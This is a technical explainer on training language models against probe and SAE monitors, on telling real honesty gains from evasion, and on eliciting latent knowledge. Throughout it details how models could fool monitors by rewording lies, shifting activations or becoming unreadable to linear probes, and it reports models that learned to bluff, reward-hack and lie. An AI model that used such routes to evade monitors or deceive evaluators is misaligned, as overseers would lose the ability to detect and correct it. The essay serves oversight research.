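Fragility to changes in the input doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model against SAE features. Li and colleagues changed only the text, not the language model or the SAE. They could choose any token that disrupted the features, even if it made no sense in the sentence. A model in training usually has to write responses that also earn task reward, and a KL penalty would discourage strange wording. It might therefore be harder for a model to evade an SAE monitor by changing its outputs than these results suggest.

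Training, however, can change the activations that the same text produces, which no edit to the input can do. An SAE feature's raw score has the same form as a linear probe's, so training could lower it in the same ways. Under the top-k rule, training could also make a feature inactive by raising other features' scores. In the example with four features, B becomes inactive if C's score rises from 0.98 to 1.01, even if B's own score stays at 1.00. If a developer penalized B only when it was active, a model could avoid the penalty by strengthening C, without weakening whatever B represents.

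The small robot-control test in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* optimized a score based on SAE features by selecting movements, not by training. To compare SAE features with plain probes as training targets, researchers would have to penalize the same behaviour with each in otherwise identical training runs, then check how often the behaviour remained.

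## How can one tell real improvement from evasion?

After a developer trains a model against a monitor, the monitor usually flags fewer responses. If ℓ is the share of responses that are lies, a lie detector flags a share of

F = ℓ · TPR + (1 − ℓ) · FPR.

Suppose a model lies in 20% of its answers, and a detector flags 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. It therefore flags 22% of all answers. After training, it flags 5%. The model may have stopped lying, so that only false alarms remain. But the detector would also flag 5% of all answers if the model still lied in 20% of them and the detector now caught only 5% of the lies. The developer can observe the share of answers flagged directly, but needs other checks to find out how often the model lies and what share of the lies the detector catches.

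### Auditing the answers

The most direct check is to establish which answers are false, as the exact program did for the Countdown puzzles. Auditors looking for evasion should sample the answers that the monitor passed, because the flagged answers show only how many alarms were false.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no lies. If the true lie rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditors can then rule out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A model that answers a million questions a day could still tell about 10,000 lies a day. To rule out rates above 0.1%, auditors would need about 3,000 answers without a lie.

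This assumes that the auditors recognize every lie, but the original grader in the lie-detector experiments missed some misleading omissions. If the auditors recognize only half of the lies, the limit doubles to about 2%.

Lies can also be concentrated in a topic that random samples rarely include. Suppose 1% of questions concern one sensitive topic, and the model lies in half of its answers about it and nowhere else. The overall lie rate is 0.5%, and an audit of 300 random answers would find no lies 22% of the time. Auditing 300 answers on that topic would almost certainly find lies, but the developer has to know which topic to choose. On some questions, auditors can't establish the truth at all, which is one reason to want a monitor.

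### Testing the old probe on known lies

A developer can save a labelled set of lies and honest answers before training, then run the same texts through the trained model and apply the original probe. Because the texts and the probe are the same, any change in the error rates must come from changes in the activations. This test revealed the damage to the probe in the LeetCode run where the model never hacked.

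A probe fitted before training can also keep working while the model's behaviour gets much worse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The model earned some reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof, but to earn the reward for the opposite verdict it had to list everything that did follow. Under some reward settings, the model learned to bluff, giving the honest verdict on at most a fifth of the statements that did not follow. On the version of the task with shorter proofs, a linear probe fitted before training could still detect from the bluffing model's activations whether a statement followed.

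The reward in this experiment never depended on the probe, so training gave the model no incentive to hide the truth from it. But the result suggests that developers can usefully compare a truth probe's output with the model's own statement and investigate any disagreements.

Even if the probe catches every saved lie, it could still miss most of the lies the trained model now writes. The original model or someone else wrote the saved lies, and the trained model may have learned to write different ones.

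### Did the wording or the activations change?

To separate the two kinds of evasion, the developer can run the trained model's responses through the original model. Let s₀ be the average score when the probe reads the original model, and s₁ the average when it reads the trained model. The total change in score is

s₁(new text) − s₀(old text) = [s₀(new text) − s₀(old text)] + [s₁(new text) − s₀(new text)].

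Suppose the original model's answers score 0.80 on average. The trained model's answers score 0.20 using the trained model's activations and 0.50 using the original model's. The new text accounts for 0.30 of the total drop of 0.60, and the changed activations account for the other 0.30.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* measures drift with the second bracket throughout training. This showed that the wording changed before the activations did. Testing only the final model would have shown that both had changed, but not in which order.

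The first bracket includes real improvement as well as evasion, because an honest answer should also score low on the original model. In simple cases, the checks would give these results:

| What training did | Does an audit find lies? | Score on the trained model | Score of the same text on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the lying | No | Low | Low |
| Changed how the model words its lies | Yes | Low | Low |
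| Changed how the model represents its lies | Yes | Low | High |

Only the audit distinguishes a model that has stopped lying from one that has reworded its lies. However, a mostly truthful model can still score high on the original model, as one DPO-trained model did in the lie-detector experiments. A high score on the original model and a low one on the trained model also doesn't prove evasion, because any training can cause representation drift.

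### How common is representation drift?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often drift damages a probe when no one is training against it. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on a model with two billion parameters and another with seven billion. Duan then updated the models in routine ways and applied the unchanged probes to them.

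Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUROC fell below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

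A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger practical loss. Across all updates, the AUROC of the probe that detects harmful requests fell by a median of 0.024, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. A developer should therefore test the old probe at the error rates used in operation.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. He compared four base models with successors that developers had trained either to chat or to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. If only rotation mattered, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% at 35°. On the models trained to imitate reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Across all the successors, the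 change in AUROC on the main test set ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

The two studies may differ partly because their probes read different positions. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In its authorship tests, probes that read the text itself transferred between base models and their trained successors with little loss. Probes that read the position where the answer forms transferred only partially, and for one model on one set of texts hardly at all.

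Even when an old probe fails badly, a developer can't infer that the model has learned to evade it, because harmless extra text can also make a probe fail. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), researchers changed a model's prompt but not its weights. A probe fitted under the original prompt had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt but only 0.16 to 0.73 under the new one. Adding padding of the same length caused similar damage.

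A good control is to train the same model without the probe penalty and measure how much the probe's score changes. A researcher reported such a test in a forum comment on the LeetCode experiments. After training without any probe, the probe's score on a fixed set of hacks fell by 0.17 at the monitored layer. The commenter gives a fall of 0.25 for a model trained with the penalty. If the two figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the fall would have happened without the penalty.

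The commenter argues that training on reward hacks teaches a model to stop regarding them as deceptive. On a 20-question quiz about whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation, the original model endorsed doing so 6 times, the model trained without a penalty 10 times, and the model trained with one 14 times. The commenter also fine-tuned the original model, without a monitor, to imitate the responses that had evaded the probe, and the probe's score fell by 0.27. Fine-tuning it to imitate deceptive-looking hacks that the original model had written on request lowered the score by 0.13.

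This would also explain why Wong and colleagues found the drift mostly around the monitored layer, which could otherwise suggest that training had targeted the probe. The commenter points out that this layer had the strongest deception signal to begin with, so a real change in what the model treats as deceptive should be clearest there. A layer that no probe monitored also shifted considerably, including in the runs without a penalty.

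The comment gives no error bars, and a difference of four answers on a 20-question quiz could easily be chance. The penalty may also have produced the larger shift by changing which hacks the model learned to write. The commenter agrees that, whatever the cause, the probe had become less useful and developers should keep checking probes after training. But the remedy depends on the cause. Preventing the model from learning to hack would address a change in what the model represents as deceptive, while a permanently frozen copy would only preserve the old reading.

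None of these measurements of drift is peer reviewed. The studies are 2026 preprints, and the re-analysis is informal. The measurements also mostly concern requests and other texts supplied to the model, whereas a developer checking for evasion needs to know how well a probe detects the trained model's own lies.

### What can a fresh probe show?

If the old probe fails, the developer can fit a new one to the trained model's activations. When Duan did this, most of the lost accuracy returned, so fine-tuning had generally moved the information rather than erasing it. Wehner and Fritz found the same result after fine-tuning against toxicity probes.

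A developer has to examine what a model writes to tell whether its behaviour improved, because a newly trained probe can detect the concept about as well whether or not it did. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new harmfulness probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 both on models trained against fixed probes, which remained harmful, and on models trained against continually refitted probes, which had become much less harmful.

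The result also depends on which texts the developer uses. Many of the texts in that study came from existing datasets or from the original model. A trained model that had found a new way to deceive might represent those texts normally and its own lies differently. On MASK, the test that measured whether the model had become more honest, fresh linear probes performed poorly even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and training hardly changed this (0.69 to 0.72 afterwards).

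Collecting the trained model's own lies is difficult if it seldom lies. If 1% of its answers were lies, an audit of 300 answers would yield about three examples. Fitting a detector on other lies may not help. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this, the refitted detector missed as many lies as the original.

A fresh probe may also respond to a topic rather than the behaviour the developer wants to detect. When someone asked one of the trained models for a bomb-making tutorial, it wrote a recipe for a "bomb" dish, meaning a delicious one. In a harmless recipe of this kind, a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The average score was low, but a monitor that flags responses by their highest-scoring token might have treated the recipe as dangerous.

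*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 preprint, identifies a more basic problem with the labels. Suppose a developer fits a truth probe on yes-or-no questions that the model has been told to answer truthfully. In every example, the true answer is also the one the instructions prescribe, so the probe could be tracking either. When the instructions call for deception, the two answers are opposites, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.7 will have an AUROC of 0.3 as a truth detector. The preprint found that the truth was still linearly recoverable in cases where such a probe gave inverted results. Fitting a new probe on the same kind of examples would repeat the mistake, so the developer needs examples where the true and prescribed answers differ.

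### Related concepts and second monitors

Training against a deception probe may leave probes for related concepts intact. A developer could keep a separate probe that detects whether the model treats a statement as false or thinks it is being tested. If the deception score falls but a separate probe still indicates that the model treats its own statement as false, the developer has reason to suspect evasion.

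Such a probe can also fail, because its direction may overlap with the training probe's, so that training lowers both scores, or its direction may have drifted. To check for unusual movement, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the models trained to imitate reasoning, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, so there was no sign that training had affected the safety direction in particular. A deception direction that moved much further than unrelated ones would be more suspicious, though the LeetCode re-analysis shows that even this could have an innocent explanation.

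A second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of lies. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40 lies out of 1,000. If they miss exactly the same lies, both miss 20%, or 200 out of 1,000. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16ρ.

With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%.

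The correlation matters even more after training against one of the monitors, because training removes the lies that this monitor catches and leaves the ones it misses. If the monitors' errors were independent, the second monitor would still catch 80% of the remaining lies. At a correlation of 0.5, it would catch 40%, and with identical errors it would catch none. These figures assume that the remaining lies resemble the ones the first monitor missed before training, but training can also produce new kinds of lies.

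In the LeetCode experiments, three judges not used in training lost almost as much accuracy as the judge that was. That comparison used only three runs, and the confidence intervals for the three losses range from 12 to 51 percentage points. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) also found that evasion learned against one monitor carried over to unseen monitors in some tests, while certain monitor designs remained effective. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore choose a monitor that differs from the one used in training in its examples, labels and design, then measure which lies both monitors miss.

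### Should developers keep refitting the probe during training?

Besides fitting a new probe after training, a developer could refit the probe throughout training so that it tracks the latest activations. Neel Nanda thinks this would probably make training against probes more effective, but it worries him more than using a fixed probe. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, for example, moving the concept to a new direction evades the probe only until the next refit. The changes that keep earning reward make the concept hard for any probe of that type to find.

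A concept could become invisible to linear probes without disappearing from the activations. Suppose the activations are two numbers. Lies produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and honest answers produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers ranks lies above honest answers better than chance, so refitting a linear probe would not help, however often the developer did it. A monitor that multiplies the numbers separates the two groups perfectly, since the product is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers.

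One reader of Nanda's essay objected that he had not shown why refitting is the worse gamble. The reader distinguished three possible outcomes: the model changes its behaviour, it shifts its activations so that the old probe fails but a new one works, or it shifts them so that new probes fail too. A shift of the second kind may be a reason to expect another like it, but not to expect one that defeats linear probes altogether. The developer would then face roughly the same gamble at each refit as at the start.

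Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on probeability and will eventually destroy it. The reader's argument treats each refit as a separate risk of similar size, while Nanda expects the risk to grow as training continues. Even if the risk at each refit stayed the same, it would accumulate. A 1% risk of losing probeability at each of 100 refits would give a total risk of about 63%.

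The reader also suggested that differentiating through the probe might be reasonable if the probe is constantly refitted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* later tested this combination. In the harmfulness runs, the refitted probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, yet new linear probes still worked almost as well as before. So far, this fits the reader's expectation that a probe can follow the shifts.

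The researchers found one hint of the effect that Nanda predicts. When they discarded the harmfulness probe after every update and fitted a new one from scratch, some later layers became harder to monitor. Other layers remained readable, and the models' behaviour improved about as much as with gradual refitting.

The runs were also short. The harmfulness training lasted 50 updates and the honesty training 30, with a KL penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests. Each LeetCode run lasted 400 updates. Developers of frontier models may train for far longer, and if training slowly makes a model harder to probe, the effect would have much more time to appear.

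## Why might a reporter say what humans would believe instead of what the model knows?

An audit can expose a deceptive model only if the auditors can tell which of its answers are false. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could get true answers from a model when no human can check them. They considered training a reporter, a component that reads the model's activations and answers questions about what the model knows. They worried that the reporter would learn to give whatever answer people would believe, because that answer is also the true one on every question people can check.

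### The vault and the diamond

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. But a thief could swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or hack the camera so it keeps showing a diamond.

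Videos have misled human evaluators in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators rewarded it because it looked like a grasp.

If the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, its activations must reflect the fake in some way. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they would count this as a clear case of it, because some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the swap and makes its predictions more accurate.

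The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer. For example, they can let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't judge.

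### Two reporters that fit the same labels

At least two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's activations and expresses them in terms humans understand. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator looks up the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

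| What happens | What the footage shows | Label from a human | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crude photo over the lens | Photo with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | A mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

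The two reporters give different answers only when the thief leaves a perfect fake. Developers would leave such scenes out of the training data if they could recognize them. If one were included by accident, its incorrect label would favour the human simulator.

A human simulator may just reason about the footage as a person would, without using the predictor's better information or trying to please or deceive anyone.

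Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved formal versions of both problems. They use the term "evaluation simulator", since the grader need not be human. If the grader makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless it favours some successful models over others.

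In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model could have learned either to recognize bugs or to predict which bugs the engineer would notice. These two strategies give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. The theorem about perfect graders doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without the mismatch of concepts that worries Christiano and colleagues most.

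Better labels help only up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that no one tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, so training discourages that imitation.

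However, a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws would get the scene right while using only human concepts. It would fail only on attacks that no person understands, such as an unknown way of corrupting the camera's memory, and a human operator can't stage those.

### Penalizing how the reporter works

Since labels alone can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues considered penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. Training would minimize

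answer loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. The researchers rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one coherent situation in which it would select the wrong reporter, even if the situation was unlikely.

A penalty on complexity may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, but it favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator needs a model of how people understand the world, and that model has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as solid objects, a short rule can count the people in it. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents the room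 as molecules, and longer still with atoms.

Developers could instead penalize computation time, because the human simulator has to draw conclusions from the footage, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, an answer may depend on so many of them that reading them takes longer than reasoning as a person would.

Harder training scenes would slow the human simulator down, but some are too hard for either reporter. If the answer depends on breaking strong encryption, the predictor can't compute it either, so the translator has no answer to read from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones. They leave open whether a well-chosen dataset could make the translator reliably faster than the human simulator.

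Another possible approach is to penalize the reporter for all the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor works out events before it works out the footage of them. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator relies on more of the predictor's computation, because it must wait until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will be visible.

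A more careful thief defeats this penalty. He hacks the camera first, and will steal the diamond only if no one can notice. Once the hack succeeds, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though it is still undecided whether he will steal it. A reporter could save computation by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It would then answer "yes" right after the hack, before an honest reporter could answer. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training scenes, training can reinforce it.

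### A reporter that answers at random

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions.

One group of proposals would reward a reporter for changing its answers when the predictor's internal state changes. For example, two scenes might have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes because it uses only the footage. The direct translator answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, so the reward should favour it.

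But a human simulator can earn the same reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a computer generates random-looking output. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 20% chance of theft. The reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "no" if the number is below 0.2. Its answers to two scenes with the same footage differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The answers contain no information about the theft, since the reporter says "no" equally often whether or not the diamond is there.

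The labelled scenes don't expose this reporter, because people are certain about those scenes and sampling from their beliefs always produces the labelled answer. Scrambling the activations can also be much simpler and faster than translating them, so penalizing complexity or computation time wouldn't reliably help.

The Alignment Research Center gave these proposals honourable mentions rather than prizes, because the counterexample relied only on assumptions the center had already published. Some prizes went to a stricter version, in which a second AI has to use the reporter's answers, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Scrambled answers don't help much with that. But a reporter might still pass by using some of its answers as a code for the second AI. It would do this on questions that people can't settle, which could include whether anyone tampered with the camera.

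### What a linear probe shares with a reporter

A linear probe for truth is a very simple reporter. Developers fit it to cases they can label and hope it will also work on cases they can't. It has the same weakness, because if truth and what humans would believe match on the labeled cases, the labels don't determine which one the probe will track.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it is gone. The second is +2 if a person would believe the diamond is there and −2 if not. In every labelled scene, the activations are either (1, 2) or (−1, −2).

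| Probe weights | Diamond safe, (1, 2) | Visible theft, (−1, −2) | Hidden theft, (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −5 | 3 |

Both probes give the same scores on every labelled scene, but only the one with weights (5, 0) detects the hidden theft. Developers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights. That penalty favours (1, 2), because a probe that relies mostly on the larger number can produce the same scores with smaller weights. In this example, the fitted probe follows human belief because the model represents belief more strongly than truth. If the sizes of the two numbers were reversed, the same procedure would produce a probe that detects the theft.

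A linear probe also differs from the reporter in the vault example, which may be a large network with its own model of human reasoning. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can track what humans would believe only if the monitored model already represents it. Language models may well do so, since they learn from text that people wrote. The same limit can also rule out the direct translator, because a weighted sum can't recover the truth if that requires a long and complicated translation.

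A probe also answers only one fixed question, while the reporter is supposed to answer any question in ordinary language. So even a probe that reliably detects theft would leave most of the original problem unsolved.

### From easy questions to hard ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) was an early test of whether probes fitted on easy cases recover the truth on hard ones. The researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

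On the hard questions, the best probe recovered 75% of the AUROC gap between the models' untruthful and truthful answers. The probes worked best in the middle layers.

On Alice's questions, the model gives the true answer, so the probes could have learned from the same labels to predict the model's output. They would then have been wrong on Bob's questions. Instead, they mostly predicted the true answer, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the vault example. That evidence is limited because Bob's errors were planted, and the models could get many of the same questions right when answering as Alice.

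*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth probes on logical variations of statements and on question answering. It found that the probes generalized reasonably well with limited supervision, and presented them as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

When two properties match in a probe's training data, the probe can learn the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to the rival every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it was almost perfectly wrong. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

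Good results on familiar cases did not show whether a probe would fail on unfamiliar ones. In a version with an instructed Llama model, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Layer choice may explain part of the contrast with the Bob experiment. In several of the models that lied to the rival, probes fitted only on ally conversations were also perfect at earlier layers and inverted at later ones. However, the game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret number, so a probe may just find a stored copy of it. The probes fitted on both kinds of conversation were also fitted on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probes.

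Developers can correct the probe in the game by also fitting it on conversations with the rival. They can't do the same in the vault, because no one can label the equivalent examples, which are the scenes where people are fooled.

Some methods try to work without labels on the hard cases. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for example, looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Both truth and human belief have this property, since a person who accepts a statement will usually reject its negation.

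In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods, along with probes fitted on easy labelled examples. One task was to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. They added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The easy examples for the probe were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

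Performance fell when the added feature was prominent in the model's activations. Another test used public statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt was a question about accuracy. The same thing happens in the two-number example when the wrong property has the larger number.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets with very few malicious examples, and mixed mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer. No method was reliable on all of these challenges, and combining easy labels with unlabelled hard examples helped only partly. A character's opinion is a crude stand-in for what human evaluators believe, but the experiments show that a truth probe can track someone's opinion instead of the truth.

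Training whole models on easy questions has similar limits. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under descriptions of weaker and stronger oversight, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. The model still has to generalize from the evaluators it was trained with to one that doesn't exist.

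### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

The counterexamples show that bad reporters are possible, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce them. Most assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which may be far too large for people to understand. Real neural networks may use concepts closer to human ones, in which case translation could be simple and training on easy questions might be enough. The probes' success on Bob's hard questions gives this objection some support.

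Christiano and colleagues agree that real networks are messier than a Bayes net, but doubt that this makes honest reporting easier. They would find it odd if a method worked on messy networks but failed on a tidy one. They also acknowledge that many people optimistic about AI safety expect the problem to be easy in practice, or expect to get by with weaker AI systems until someone solves it.

They focus on the worst case mainly because a method might work on AI systems of about human ability and fail soon afterwards. Developers might then get little warning and have little time to find a replacement. A method that works whatever the model learns would avoid this risk. They also argue that theory is quicker, since they can reject many proposals on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and that experimenters can learn what to look for from each counterexample.

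In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The proofs by Friedl and colleagues don't rule one out, because they cover training based only on a model's behaviour, and a penalty on the reporter's internal computation uses more than that. Experiments can't fully settle how much the worst case matters in practice, because researchers need to know the answers to hard questions to score a probe on them, so they can only imitate cases where no one knows the answers.

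## What happens when a planner searches for plans that a reporter approves?

In the vault example, developers want a reporter so that they can reject plans that tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues hope that, with a truthful reporter, the system could keep searching for plans with good-looking footage without being rewarded for tampering. An evaluator who learns that the diamond will be gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. But a search for plans that the reporter approves can also find plans that it approves by mistake.

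### Most approved plans can be safe and the chosen one unsafe

Suppose the planner considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 1,000 keep the diamond safe. Another 10,000 lose the diamond but end with convincing footage of it. A reporter that is a human simulator answers as a person watching the footage would, so it approves all 10,000. If it also approves 990 of the safe plans, only 9% of the approved plans are safe. Such a reporter adds little, because people were already judging the plans by their footage.

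A direct translator, which answers from the predictor's internal information, should do much better. Suppose it is reliable in ordinary cases but makes rare mistakes, approving 99% of the 1,000 safe plans and 0.01% of the 999,000 unsafe ones. It then approves 990 safe plans and about 100 unsafe ones, so about 91% of the approved plans are safe, compared with 0.1% of all the plans.

However, the planner picks the approved plan whose predicted footage looks best. Footage of a real diamond might include dust on the lens or a guard walking past, while a plan that takes over the camera can show a flawless picture. If even one of the 100 wrongly approved plans does this, the planner will choose it.

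If the planner instead picked an approved plan at random, it would choose a safe one 91% of the time. Picking the best-looking approved plan would be just as safe if the reporter's mistakes had nothing to do with appearance, because that plan would be equally likely to be any of the approved ones. But if the planner made ten such choices, each from a new set of plans, all ten would be safe only 38% of the time.

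A smaller search is less likely to find a plan that the reporter wrongly approves, but also less likely to find a safe plan. The table assumes that the planner examines a random sample of the million plans, and that every wrongly approved plan looks better than every safe one.

| Plans examined | Chooses an unsafe plan | Chooses a safe plan | Finds no approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 89.7% |
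| 1,000 | 9.5% | 56.9% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 36.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the search helps more if wrongly approved plans rarely look much better than safe ones. Suppose only one of the 100 wrongly approved plans has unusually good footage, and the other 99 look like ordinary safe plans. A search of 10,000 plans has a 1% chance of including that one. The total risk of choosing an unsafe plan is then about 10%, nearly all of it from the other 99. A planner that searched all million plans would always choose the one with unusually good footage.

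A more accurate reporter may not help a full search. If the developer cuts the rate of false approvals to 0.001%, about 10 unsafe plans pass and 99% of the approved plans are safe, but the planner still chooses an unsafe plan if one of those 10 has the best footage. To expect fewer than one false approval among N unsafe plans, the developer needs a false approval rate below 1/N. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, far too many for any test to establish such a rate.

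### How could a truthful reporter be wrong?

A direct translator can report only what the predictor represents, and developers train the predictor only to predict footage. Suppose a plan permanently replaces the camera's signal with a recording of the diamond. The real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same internal variable for the diamond in the recording. If an evaluator asked whether the diamond was in the vault, the direct translator would read that variable and answer "yes", even if a thief had taken the real one.

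Asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors would expose this plan, because the predictor has to represent the switch to the recording. But another plan might build a more capable AI. The predictor couldn't predict that AI's individual actions, but it could still predict that the footage would look normal. Similarly, a chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure who will win. The evaluator would then need to ask whether the plan builds such an AI, and other plans might require further questions. These predictors are hypothetical, like the other worst-case counterexamples.

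The planner may also use information that the predictor lacks. A teacher who sees only a finished essay may be unable to tell that the student copied it. Similarly, the reason for choosing a plan may exist only in the planner's computation, where a reporter that reads the predictor can't detect it. Developers could let the reporter read the planner's activations too, or build the predictor, planner and reporter as small separate outputs of one shared network.

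### Searching against a fixed reporter or training the model it reads

If the developer keeps the weights of the predictor and reporter fixed, the planner can change only the plan. As with a frozen copy, a given plan always gets the same answer, so the search can only find the 100 mistakes that already exist. Once the developer discovers a wrongly approved plan and blocks it, that plan stays blocked. The same is true if the planner is a separate network that learns from experience which plans pass, since learning only makes the search more efficient.

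Training the model whose activations the reporter reads can cause the reporter to make new mistakes. A plan that the reporter correctly rejected before an update can pass afterwards because the network now represents the theft differently. Suppose an update causes the reporter to misread another 0.1% of the unsafe plans. Then about 1,100 unsafe plans pass instead of 100, and only 47% of the approved plans are safe. The error rates the developer measured before the update no longer apply, whether the cause is evasion through activations or representation drift.

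Sharing a network between the planner and the reporter gives the reporter access to the planner's information. It is also risky, because rewarding the planner for approved plans changes the layers that the reporter reads. Continuing to train the network to predict footage gives some protection, because the network needs information about a theft to predict what the camera will show. But that information can still move to a part of the activations that the reporter doesn't use.

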